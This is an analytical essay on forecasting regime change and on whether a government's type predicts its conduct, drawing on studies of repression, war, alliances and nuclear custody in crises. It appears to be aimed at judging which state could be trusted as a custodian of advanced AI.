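The political scientist Aaron Friedberg remembers the period differently. In CFR's *Miscalculating on China, With Aaron L. Friedberg*, he says that both parties expected China to support the international system, open its economy and, eventually, liberalise its politics. He calls the policy a gamble rather than a blunder, and complains mainly that officials made too little effort to check whether it was working. Some of MacroPolo's own evidence supports his account, including George H. W. Bush's 1998 claim that commercial incentives make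 the move to democracy "inexorable". At CFR's *C.V. Starr & Co. Annual Lecture on China* (2025), Shambaugh says the aim was to "liberalize" China, not to "democratize" it, and that even the attempt to liberalize it basically failed.

Johnston is right that officials did not base the policy on China becoming a democracy by a particular date, but presidents did expect Chinese politics to become freer, as Friedberg argues. That weaker prediction also failed. Johnston himself finds essentially no progress on political and civil rights, and considerable regression under Xi Jinping. But we cannot tell how badly the officials misjudged the odds, because a president who privately gave liberalisation a 30 percent chance could have made the same speech as one who gave it 90 percent.

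The forecast may also have helped prevent the outcome it predicted. Friedberg says Chinese leaders believed that trade and Western ideas could end their rule, so they worked to prevent that. Davis (2025) reports in *What Happened to "Engagement" with China* that Robert Gates, the former CIA director, thinks engagement might have been succeeding, because entrepreneurs were becoming a rival source of power, and that Xi set out to reverse this. If Gates is right, the same policy could have produced a freer China under a different leader, and Rowen could not have predicted from income figures which leader China would get.

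### Who expected the Soviet collapse?

When Chang extended his prediction by a year, a column in Israel National News compared him to Andrei Amalrik, the Soviet dissident who wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring the country down in the early 1980s, and its non-Russian peoples to then break away. The war never happened and the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991, but it did break up along national lines.

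Emmanuel Todd, a French demographer, did better with *The Final Fall* in 1976. He noticed rising infant deaths in official Soviet figures, took this as a sign of deep decay, and expected the system to fall within ten to thirty years. In 1978 the historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse also predicted serious trouble between the Soviet nationalities, but she expected it to come largely from the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia. Instead, the Baltic republics were the first to leave the Soviet Union, and the Central Asian republics were among the last.

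American intelligence agencies recognized the Soviet crisis but were slow to expect the collapse. CIA analysts had reported since the 1970s that the Soviet economy was slowing. In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in November 1989, the agencies judged that the crisis would most likely continue for two years without the regime losing control. The CIA's head of analysis dissented and expected more upheaval. In a new estimate a year later, the agencies gave about even odds to further decline short of anarchy, and no more than one chance in five each to anarchy, military intervention and a recovery. In April 1991 the CIA paper *The Soviet Cauldron* warned that hardliners were preparing to seize control by force. They attempted a coup in August, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

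The warnings therefore became useful about a year before the collapse. A year's notice helps a president manage a crisis, but someone choosing a custodian for AI has to look much further ahead. Failing to predict the collapse years ahead was not necessarily foolish, since base rates in 1985 implied at most a 17 percent chance of it happening within six years.

### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

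The economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation for such surprises in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989. People under a dictatorship often hide what they think because open opposition is dangerous. The danger falls as more people protest, so each person has a threshold, the number of protesters at which they will join. Nobody can observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own until they face the choice.

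The table follows Kuran's example of ten people. Each number is how many people must already be protesting before a given person joins. In both towns, one person would protest whatever happens and one never would.

| Town | Thresholds of the ten people | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A, after one person changes | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
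| B | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| B, after the same change | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

Town A starts with one protester, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Then a small incident, perhaps a policeman being rude, lowers the second person's threshold from two to one. That person joins, and with two people now protesting, the third joins, then the fourth, until nine of the town's ten people are protesting. The same incident in town B adds only one protester, because the third person there is waiting for three.

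An outsider would see one protester in each town and have no reason to expect the towns to turn out differently. A secret poll would hardly help, even if everyone answered honestly, because an error of 1 in a single person's answer would change the forecast for town A from one protester to nine. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. In January 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin told an audience that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution.

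Kuran's model explains why the date of a revolution is hard to predict, but it does not rule out all forecasts. Someone who studied a thousand towns could still learn that towns with lower thresholds revolt more often, and use that base rate to make forecasts. The model is also hard to refute, since it fits both a quiet country and one in revolt. It mainly covers mass protest, but insiders bring down many dictators. A similar cascade could happen inside a ruling party, though, if most of its senior members wanted the leader gone and each was waiting for others to speak first.

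### Russian democracy in the 1990s

After 1991, American officials had higher hopes for democracy in Russia than in China. MacroPolo notes that the discussions of promoting democracy in Clinton's security strategies dealt mostly with Russia, the former communist countries to its west, and some of the smaller African and Asian states. Freedom House rated Russia "partly free" through the 1990s. It changed the rating to "not free" for 2004, during Vladimir Putin's first years in power, and has kept it there.

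In 1997 the political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein compared Russia with Weimar Germany and warned of an authoritarian, nationalist turn. The same year George Kennan, the American diplomat who had shaped the early Cold War policy of containment, wrote that expanding NATO would inflame Russian nationalism and harm Russian democracy. Russia did become more nationalist and less democratic, but that alone doesn't prove Kennan was right about the cause, because Putin might have taken the same path if NATO had never expanded.

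A base rate would have supported the optimists about Russia. At the average failure rate of 2.4 percent a year, a democracy has only a 22 percent chance of breaking down within ten years. A forecaster could have argued for a higher figure because Russian democracy was so new, or rejected the base rate because scholars disagree about whether Russia in the 1990s was a democracy.

Russia also counts against Rowen's rule, because it became much richer after 1999 while losing freedom. Rowen could reply that his rule excluded countries that depend on oil and gas, as Russia does. But a forecaster in 1996 would have had to decide whether to class Russia, with its large industrial economy, as an oil state like Saudi Arabia or an industrial country like South Korea.

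### Warnings about the United States

Few political scientists expected serious democratic decline in the United States. Adam Przeworski thought the country's wealth and long democratic history made the chance of collapse "practically zero". Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, quotes him and argues that the decline was nonetheless predictable.

Part of her case is that waves of new democracies followed the revolutions of 1848 and both world wars, and each time many of them soon failed. Anyone who knew this should have expected reversals after the expansion of democracy that ended around 2005. This argument is reasonable for new democracies, but it does not explain trouble in a very old one.

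For the United States, Berman turns to scholars such as Seymour Martin Lipset and Robert Dahl, who tried after 1945 to understand why democracy had collapsed in Germany, a rich and educated country. They concluded that, besides good institutions, democracy needs limited inequality, social mobility, and political divisions that cut across one another, so that people who disagree about religion may agree about taxes. Berman argues that America has been losing all three, as inequality has risen, mobility has fallen, and party, education and place of residence increasingly line up.

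This account fits the facts, and Rau and Stokes's finding that inequality predicts erosion gives it some independent support. But Berman made the argument after the decline had begun. She does not name a scholar who used these theories to predict it with a date or a probability, and she grants that the postwar work was often impressionistic. American inequality had been rising since about 1980, so someone applying the theory in 1990 might have predicted a decline that was still thirty-five years away. A researcher could test the theory by scoring every rich democracy on Lipset's conditions in 2000, then checking whether the lowest-scoring countries declined most.

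In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), Juan Linz gave an earlier warning about presidential systems in general. A president and a legislature can each claim to speak for the voters, and when they clash, there is no democratic rule for deciding who should win. Fixed terms make it hard to remove a president in a crisis. Linz treated the United States as an exception, partly because its parties were loose coalitions whose members often voted with the other side. His argument implied that the danger would grow if the parties became disciplined, as they since have.

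Linz's forecast was good about where trouble might come from but wrong about its form. He feared deadlock between the branches, but V-Dem's experts found that Congress largely stopped checking the president in 2025, when his own party controlled it. An institution designed to prevent deadlock could have failed to prevent this. Treisman's survival models also show no clear extra risk of breakdown in presidential systems.

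### The forecasts people remember

The predictions in this section are a biased sample, because people remember the dramatic ones. For a 1920 study, Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz went through two years of the *New York Times* after the Russian Revolution and counted 91 reports that the Bolsheviks had fallen or were about to. Hardly anyone remembers those reports, but Amalrik's book became famous because the Soviet Union did eventually collapse. Berman quotes Václav Havel's 1990 claim that his country had set out on the road to democracy as an example of the optimism of the time. That forecast has held up in the Czech Republic, which is still a democracy, but few people would think to count it as a success.

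Selective memory can make forecasters seem much less accurate than they are. Suppose experts make 200 ten-year forecasts about whether regimes will survive. They predict survival 180 times and are right 162 times, and they predict collapse 20 times and are right 5 times. Their overall accuracy is 84 percent (167 of 200). Someone who forgets every correct forecast of survival would remember only 38 forecasts, 5 of them right, and would put their accuracy at 13 percent.

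But 84 percent does not make these experts good forecasters, because someone who always predicted survival would have been right 177 times. The experts did know something, since the regimes they expected to collapse fell two and a half times as often as the others. Still, they would have done better to give those regimes a 25 percent chance of collapse than to predict it outright. Mann's correct forecast of continuity in China is also weak evidence of insight, because continuity is the usual outcome.

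People also misremember their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely outcomes such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao were. When they later asked the students to recall their answers, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. So people who now say they always knew that China would stay authoritarian, or that American democracy was in danger, should be able to show a written record from the time.

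To get a fair sample, researchers would choose the sources before looking at the outcomes. They could take every article on the future of a large country's regime from a fixed list of journals and government archives in 1985, 1995 and 2005, including those that predicted no change. Coders who did not know the author's reputation would record each prediction, its deadline and its stated confidence. The researchers would then score every forecast over the same periods and compare it with a base rate calculated only from data available when the forecast was made.

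Comparing forecasters would also require more countries than the four in this section. The United States, China, the Soviet Union and Russia have had only a few major changes of regime since 1950, so one lucky guess about 1991 could make someone look like the best forecaster. Adding India, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey, Nigeria and other large states would provide more changes in both directions, including some that few people outside those countries remember predicting.

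## Whether a government's type predicts how it uses power

A forecaster who correctly predicted every great power's type of government in 2045 would still have to predict how those governments would treat people. The worked example in the first section assumed that a democracy has a 0.8 chance of behaving well and an autocracy a 0.2 chance. Research on repression, war and treaties suggests that so large a gap is plausible for how a full democracy treats its own citizens, but much less plausible for how it treats foreigners.

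### Repression at home

On average, democracies kill, torture and imprison fewer of their own people than autocracies do. In *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, Davenport and Armstrong (2004) found that democracy made no difference to repression until it reached a certain level, after which repression fell steadily as democracy increased. Many researchers had assumed that each step towards democracy brought a similar improvement. The study covered more than 140 countries from 1976 to 1996 and used two methods. One, called LOESS, draws a curve through the data piece by piece, and the other estimates the effect of each level of democracy separately. Neither assumes a straight-line relationship, and both gave the same result.

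That level is well above Polity's threshold for a democracy, 6 out of 10. Woodbury (2012), in *Democracy and Human Rights*, summarises the result as no improvement at scores of 7 or below, a small improvement at 8 or 9, and a strong one only at 10.

Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, found much the same with data up to 2001 and looked for the parts of democracy that matter most. They compared each country's institutions with its score five years later on the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, where torture is rare and the rule of law secure, to 5, where the state terrorises the whole population. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of a worse score. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Each row gives the effect of reaching Polity's top mark for that feature.

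| Feature at Polity's top mark | Odds of worse repression five years later |
|---|---|
| Limits on the executive | 64% lower |
| Competition between parties | 86% lower |
| Openness of the top office to outsiders | 68% lower |
| Competitive election of the executive | About 7 times higher |
| All four together | 89% lower |

The worsening shown for elections roughly cancels an improvement that the model attributes to earlier steps towards competitive elections, so the net effect is close to zero. The elections figure also reflects a small group of countries, mostly in Latin America, that held elections but restricted parties or left the executive largely unchecked. The combined figure is more reliable than the individual rows, which are imprecise because countries with top marks for both limits and party competition nearly always have top marks for everything else. Merely scoring 6 or more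 had no clear effect.

Part of the benefit of full democracy may come from how researchers define it. Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, tested many proposed causes of repression by measuring how much each improved a model's predictions for cases not used to fit it. Few improved them substantially. Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, which Hill and Jones attributed to overlapping definitions. A government that jails its opponents cannot get full marks for party competition, so the finding that full democracies seldom jail their opponents is almost circular. The result for torture is more informative, because a country can hold fair elections while its police torture suspects. Features of the legal system were among the better predictors, which gives some support to the view that courts matter.

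### How much governments of one type differ

Conduct varies widely among democracies and among autocracies. India and Colombia hold competitive elections but have often scored 4 on the Political Terror Scale, while Singapore, an electoral autocracy, usually scores 1 or 2. Among autocracies, Davenport found in *State Repression and the Tyrannical Peace* (2007) that single-party regimes tended to be less repressive than other kinds. That average is a poor guide to how a particular party will behave, as China's mass detention of Uyghurs shows. A single regime can also change greatly over time, as it did in China between Mao's rule and Deng's, compared earlier.

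Even the strongest democracies become more repressive when they feel threatened. Woodbury studied the records of 24 of them from 1990 to 2007 and found more abuse during wars, internal unrest and economic trouble, and in countries with larger foreign-born populations. A free press made no significant difference. She cites research by Christopher Einolf showing that governments most often torture non-citizens and others not treated as full members of society. Voters may not punish a government for abusing people they fear or dislike.

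Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that democratic institutions stop limiting torture when a government faces violent dissent. Crime can have a similar effect. *Violence Breeds Violence* (Rivera Celestino, 2012) found that democracies with higher murder rates committed more abuses, in data on 49 countries from 1981 to 2004. It cites a 1988 survey in which 47 percent of Venezuelans supported lethal violence against criminals. Police may also abuse people without orders, so a government's record partly reflects how well it controls its forces.

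Anyone forecasting how a custodian will behave therefore needs to specify what threats it will face. A democracy that had just won a dangerous race against a rival and feared sabotage at home would be in the circumstances where democratic protections have worked worst.

### What the threshold means for a country that slips

If Davenport and Armstrong are right, a full democracy can lose most of its advantage in human rights before it stops being a democracy. V-Dem's boundary between liberal and electoral democracy differs from the boundary between 9 and 10 on Polity's scale, but both depend heavily on limits on the executive. The decline that V-Dem recorded for the United States in 2025 was largest in those limits, while the country's scores for elections held up. That moves the country towards competitive elections with a weakly constrained executive, a combination that did little for human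 rights in the data of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, has marked the United States down much further than V-Dem has.

| Polity score | Benefit for human rights, in Woodbury's summary | When the United States had such a score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong | Before 2016 |
| 8 or 9 | Small | 8 in 2016 and again in 2021 |
| 7 or below | None | 5 in 2020, and 0 since January 2025 |

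The score of 0 is based on the assumption that the president has unlimited authority, which is hard to reconcile with his defeats in court. A score of 8 would be easier to defend, but even that is in the range where the measured benefit is small.

The studies are less informative about countries where democracy is declining, because much of their evidence comes from comparing countries that have been strong democracies for decades with countries that never were. A country whose democracy score falls from 10 to 8 keeps most of its judges, lawyers and police training, so its conduct may deteriorate slowly or not at all. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, also found no support for the old idea that half-democracies repress more than full autocracies. But Davenport and Appel (2022), in *Stopping state repression*, argue that large-scale repression, once started,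 tends to continue unless something disrupts it, so restoring the institutions might not end the abuse quickly.

The threshold can change the result of the earlier worked example. Assume the chances of being a democracy are still 0.8 for country A and 0.1 for country B, but any democracy in either country would be below the threshold and have only a 0.4 chance of behaving well. A's chance of behaving well then falls from 0.68 to 0.36 and B's from 0.26 to 0.22, so the ratio between them falls from 2.6 to 1.6. Racing is still worthwhile, because the ratio exceeds the required 1.33. If a democracy below the threshold behaves no better than an autocracy, the ratio is 1 and racing only adds risk.

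### War between states

Democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another. Political scientists call this the democratic peace, and it is one of the strongest patterns in their field. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden common cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the pattern away. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

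Such a cause could still exist. Chiba and Gartzke (2021), in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, point out that something must produce democracy, and that the same conditions may also produce peace. Candidates include trade, settled borders, and membership of the American-led alliances after 1945, which was far more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. If those alliances kept the peace because their members feared the Soviet Union, the peace might not last if a single power became dominant and there was no common enemy. Still, Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that the best statistical work supports democracy as a main cause of peace between similarly democratic states, though with less certainty about why.

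By most counts, democracies go to war about as often as autocracies do, but they fight autocracies rather than each other. V-Dem estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, so the democratic peace gives most people no assurance about an American custodian. The World (2021) describes a study by David Altman and colleagues in which pairs of strong democracies were the least likely to fight and pairs of clear autocracies also seldom fought, but similarity gave little protection to pairs of countries with mixed institutions. A decline in American democracy could therefore weaken the country's peace with other democracies as well as the protection of Americans.

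### Enemy civilians and covert action

When democracies do fight, their institutions give enemy civilians little protection. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes studied wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies were no less likely than autocracies to target civilians deliberately, and somewhat more likely to in long wars of attrition. Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, and American firebombing killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

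Downes gives two main reasons why states target civilians. They are desperate to win a bloody war while losing fewer of their own soldiers, or they want to annex land whose inhabitants are hostile. Elections can make the desperation worse, because voters care more about their own soldiers than about enemy civilians. Whatever its regime, a state with a decisive AI advantage could expect to win quickly and would have little reason to be desperate, but it could still want to annex land.

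Democracies have also secretly overthrown or tried to overthrow other governments, including elected ones. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six open American attempts to change a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the covert attempts, and at least six of the covert attempts aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. These numbers do not show that democracies do this more than autocracies, because nobody has an equally complete list for the Soviet Union, which also sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Dov Levin counted election interference by both powers and found that the United States intervened in 81 foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, and the Soviet Union or Russia in 36. But the United States had more opportunities, because more of its friends and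 clients held competitive elections.

Defenders of the democratic peace can reply that American leaders kept these operations secret partly because they expected Congress and the public to object to an open attack. That suggests democratic limits restrain leaders when Congress and the public know about their actions. But those limits offer other countries little protection from AI-assisted sabotage or propaganda, since a custodian could deny responsibility for it.

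### Alliances and treaties

A custodian might also promise other states that it will not attack them, or that it will share the benefits of its AI. The claim that democracies keep such promises more reliably than autocracies is less settled than the democratic peace or the repression threshold.

Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found in 2000 that allies honoured their commitments in about 75 percent of the wars that tested them between 1816 and 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the data in 2018 and put the rate at 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent from 1945 to 2003. The fall is so large that the period seems to matter at least as much as any fixed trait of the countries. The most reliable post-war alliances may have deterred attacks and so never faced a test, so the low rate does not mean that post-war alliances were useless.

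Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break alliances in wartime. A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies might be the less reliable allies, because power passes between groups with different preferences. In 2009 Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel offered a partial answer. They found that autocracies became more likely to abandon an alliance when a new leader depended on different supporters from the last one, but democracies did not. A deal with China may therefore be least secure when a successor to Xi builds a new base of support.

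American climate policy shows why the average for democracies can be misleading. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left it under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Both exits were legal, so a count of broken treaties would not include them, but other countries could not rely on American participation for more than four years at a time.

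Beth Simmons, in *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000), examined a narrower promise, the one countries make to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Countries with a strong rule of law were much more likely to keep it, while more democratic countries were, if anything, more likely to break it. Currency rules are very different from limits on AI weapons, but the result again suggests that legal limits and elections can have different effects.

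### Elections, limits on the executive, and leaders

Democracies might behave better for several reasons, each of which implies a different forecast. Voters may remove abusive leaders, courts and legislatures may stop them, or democracies may choose leaders of better character.

The evidence that elections alone restrain governments is weak. In *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?*, Hendrix (2015) gives the example of Álvaro Uribe, whom Colombians twice elected president on a hardline platform that led to some of Latin America's worst abuses in recent decades. Hendrix and Idean Salehyan also studied over 12,000 protests, strikes, riots and attacks in Africa between 1990 and 2013. Governments used lethal force in 6.5 percent of events in democracies and 8.5 percent in non-democracies, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared similar events, such as violent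 riots against the government.

Hendrix suggests that African democracies kill fewer protesters because their opponents have peaceful alternatives and so use violence less, not because the governments are more restrained. The result is preliminary and may not apply outside Africa. Democracies there were also less likely to use tear gas, arrests and other non-lethal force, even in similar events, so the study does not rule out restraint altogether.

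The evidence is stronger for limits on the executive. Such limits accompany the fall in repression above the threshold, legal institutions predict repression relatively well, and countries with a strong rule of law kept their monetary promises. When researchers measure the parts of democracy separately, peace between democracies also seems to depend more on limits on the executive and an active civil society than on elections. None of these studies is an experiment, and countries with independent courts tend to have many other advantages.

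Individual leaders are easier to study because chance sometimes removes them. Jones and Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office. They estimated that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six others raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect. The effect was strongest in autocracies where no party or legislature restrained the leader.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken applied the same idea to assassinations. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Whether a bullet kills its target is largely luck, so countries where the attempt failed make a good comparison group. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions. Successful assassinations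 also changed the intensity of some wars already under way.

Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam used the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state to study which leaders start conflicts. Leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat were among the most likely to start them, as were former rebels. A forecaster can look up the current leader's background but not that of whoever will be leader in 2045.

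If limits restrain leaders, a regime's type should affect how much its conduct varies as well as how good that conduct is on average. Strong limits force a cruel president and a decent one into fairly similar policies. Without such limits, policy depends on who is in charge, which may be why leaders mattered most in autocracies in Jones and Olken's study. This is partly why the Chinese government's conduct in the 2040s is hard to forecast, and the American government's would become harder to forecast if Congress and the courts stopped checking presidents.

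### A government that does not need its citizens

All this evidence comes from governments that needed many people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey orders, but a custodian with advanced AI and robots might need very few.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain repression by the size of a leader's "winning coalition", the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader who needs millions of supporters has to provide things that benefit nearly everyone, such as safety and fair courts. A leader who needs only a few hundred can pay them off with money taken from everyone else and repress anyone who complains. AI would shrink a president's coalition only if it let him stay in power after losing an election. If machines kept carrying out his orders after a defeat, he would need only the support of the people who control them.

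Elections would also do less to prevent war. Voters turn against wars partly because their relatives die in them, and few would die in a war fought by drones. Hendrix's explanation would fail too, since opponents of a democracy or a dictatorship might stay peaceful only because resistance was hopeless. We could then infer nothing about the government's restraint from a low number of shootings.

Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government does not depend on its people's work. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young found in 2013 that states with income from oil and gas, which need less tax from their citizens, violated personal rights more. Norway is an exception. It had strong courts, parties and a free press before it found oil, which suggests that existing limits on a government's power can survive when it comes to depend less on its people. Norway's example is limited,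 though, because the state still relies on Norwegians to staff its police and army.

Colonial rule is a closer parallel to overwhelming power. During the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya in the 1950s, Britain was a democracy at home but ruled people who could not vote it out. The colonial authorities hanged more than 1,000 Kenyans and detained tens of thousands without trial, many of whom were tortured. An outcry in Parliament eventually hastened the closing of the camps, but only after guards beat eleven detainees to death at Hola in 1959, more than six years into the emergency. Members of Parliament could act only because they had learned of the deaths and ministers still answered to them.

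A leader's character would still matter, probably more than it does now, because a decent person can refrain from abusing power even when nobody could stop them. But character is the hardest of the three to forecast, and it protects people only until the next leader takes over.

Limits on the executive could also survive, but only if they apply directly to the AI systems. Today, a court that rules against a president relies on officials, police and soldiers to respect the ruling. If the president no longer needs those people, the ruling has force only if the AI systems will stop when a court orders it and the president cannot change that alone. Amodei has proposed that autonomous weapons stop on a court's order.

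## How governments have kept dangerous technologies

Several governments have gone through coups, purges or collapse while holding nuclear weapons, and there is no evidence that any of them lost a working weapon. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of four such countries: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. The book lists nine states that had built nuclear weapons, leaving out Israel, so nearly half had a political crisis that affected the weapons' security or control over their use.

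### Algiers, 1961

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara, engineers were preparing a plutonium device for France's fourth nuclear test. They had planned to explode it around May 1, but de Gaulle ordered them to do it sooner. Maurice Challe, who led the coup, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test. By one account, he asked Thiry to keep the bomb for the rebels because "it will always be useful".

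Thiry hesitated for about a day. The commander of French forces in the Sahara had sided with Challe, and some of the troops at the base openly sympathised with the coup. A colonel kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The engineers sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy as a decoy while one of them drove the device's core to the test tower in his Citroën 2CV. They detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on April 25. The coup had collapsed about four hours earlier, but nobody at the base knew.

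Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on this episode, thinks the device was never in much danger. The rebels did not try to capture the base, and they could hardly have used a test device as a weapon. In his view, de Gaulle mainly wanted the test to show who governed France, although Thiry chose the day partly because he feared the device would be captured. Institutions offered little protection, because the base answered to Paris for its tests but to the Sahara command for law and order, so a rebel commander could send it orders that looked valid. The outcome depended on Thiry and on luck, since the coup was short and the bomb was crude.

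### China's Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, and his young supporters, the Red Guards, soon reached the weapons programme. Staff at the main weapons factory split into rival factions. In October 1966 the new missile force fired a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Some people thought the test was unauthorised. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, later wrote that an accident would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

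In early 1967 Mao's nephew led a group that tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had them intercepted. The military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In February soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai, the province where the weapons factory stood. Premier Zhou Enlai then imposed martial law there and put the army in charge of the factory.

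A few senior officials kept China's nuclear weapons safe, with the help of soldiers who still obeyed them. Afterwards the party built an institution to do the same job. According to Mark Stokes's chapter on China, the party moved the main warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi and kept most warheads apart from the missiles, under a separate unit. This made the weapons slower to use, which was a real military disadvantage. Stokes has limited evidence about the motive, and fear of a Soviet attack may also explain the move. Either way, the arrangement protected the party leadership's control of the weapons and gave nobody else a say in how the leadership used them.

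### The Soviet collapse

In January 1990, during an uprising in Soviet Azerbaijan, nationalists reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons near Baku. A witness told Nikolai Sokov that civilians blocked a runway to stop bombers from flying the weapons out, and that one crew fired its plane's cannon into the concrete, closer and closer to the crowd, until people scattered. The story rests largely on this anonymous witness, though a second source confirmed its outline. The scare led the army to withdraw nuclear weapons from most of the smaller republics, and it had probably finished by the spring of 1991. Because of this hasty decision, only four of the fifteen new states had nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

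During the coup of August 1991, the plotters, who included the Soviet defence minister, cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home and took the portable console that let him authorise a nuclear launch. He was without it for about 73 hours. By some accounts the plotters held all three such consoles at one point, but the heads of the three strategic services shut them out of the command system. If so, the Soviet nuclear safeguards worked because three officers ignored their own minister.

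After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine tried to gain the power to block launches from its territory and ordered a study of how to bypass the launch codes. Some officers who controlled strategic missiles or bombers there swore loyalty to Ukraine. By the middle of 1992 Russia controlled most of the arsenal or was close to doing so, and the last warheads left Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. Sokov finds no evidence that any warheads went missing, but he thinks control hung by "a very thin thread".

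In the settlement, Western governments were also choosing a custodian. They wanted one country to inherit the Soviet arsenal, and they backed Russia, which was then trying to become a democracy. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for the warheads. Twenty years later it seized Crimea, and in 2022 Vladimir Putin used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine against a full invasion. Leaving the weapons in four new states might have been even more dangerous, but anyone who favoured Russia because of its government in 1992 was relying on a forecast of the next thirty years that turned out to be wrong.

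### South Africa disarms before majority rule

South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them in 1990, shortly after he took office, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, a year before the first election in which all adults could vote. By then officials had shredded most of the technical records. International inspectors checked the uranium accounts and found no sign of a hidden weapon.

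De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose once the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola. Critics suspect he also did not want a black-led government to inherit them. Both motives probably mattered. His decision to give up the bombs removed the danger, but he made it in secret, as his predecessors had when they decided to build them.

### Counting the close calls

No weapon was lost in Algiers, the Cultural Revolution, Baku, the August coup or the Soviet break-up, but five crises are too few to show that the risk was low. If each had carried a 30 percent chance of losing a weapon, there would still have been a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of losing none. Even with a 45 percent risk per crisis, that chance would be just above 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Three of the five crises happened in one country within about three years, so they may not be independent.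 The record may also be incomplete, because a government that lost a bomb would try hard to hide it.

The record looks worse by the standard for trustworthy custody. In August 1991, Soviet nuclear weapons stayed in the government's possession, but the leaders of an attempted coup controlled them for three days. A similar takeover of AI systems would count as a failure of lawful control, even if nobody outside the government gained access to them.

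The United States had no comparable crisis before 2013, but it came closer in January 2021. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, told colleagues not to carry out a launch order without involving him. His post was advisory, and he had no authority to veto such an order. Thiry, the Soviet commanders and Milley all faced doubts about whom to obey or how far, and the formal rules did not resolve them. We can conclude that individuals matter in such crises, but we cannot assume that a suitable person will usually be in place.

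### Two promises about germ warfare

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. He gave up little, because the country had nuclear weapons, his advisers doubted that germs would be reliable in battle, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction mainly helped poorer states. Scientists and members of Congress had also been pressing for change since 1968, when thousands of sheep died near a site in Utah where the army was testing nerve gas. The CIA kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975.

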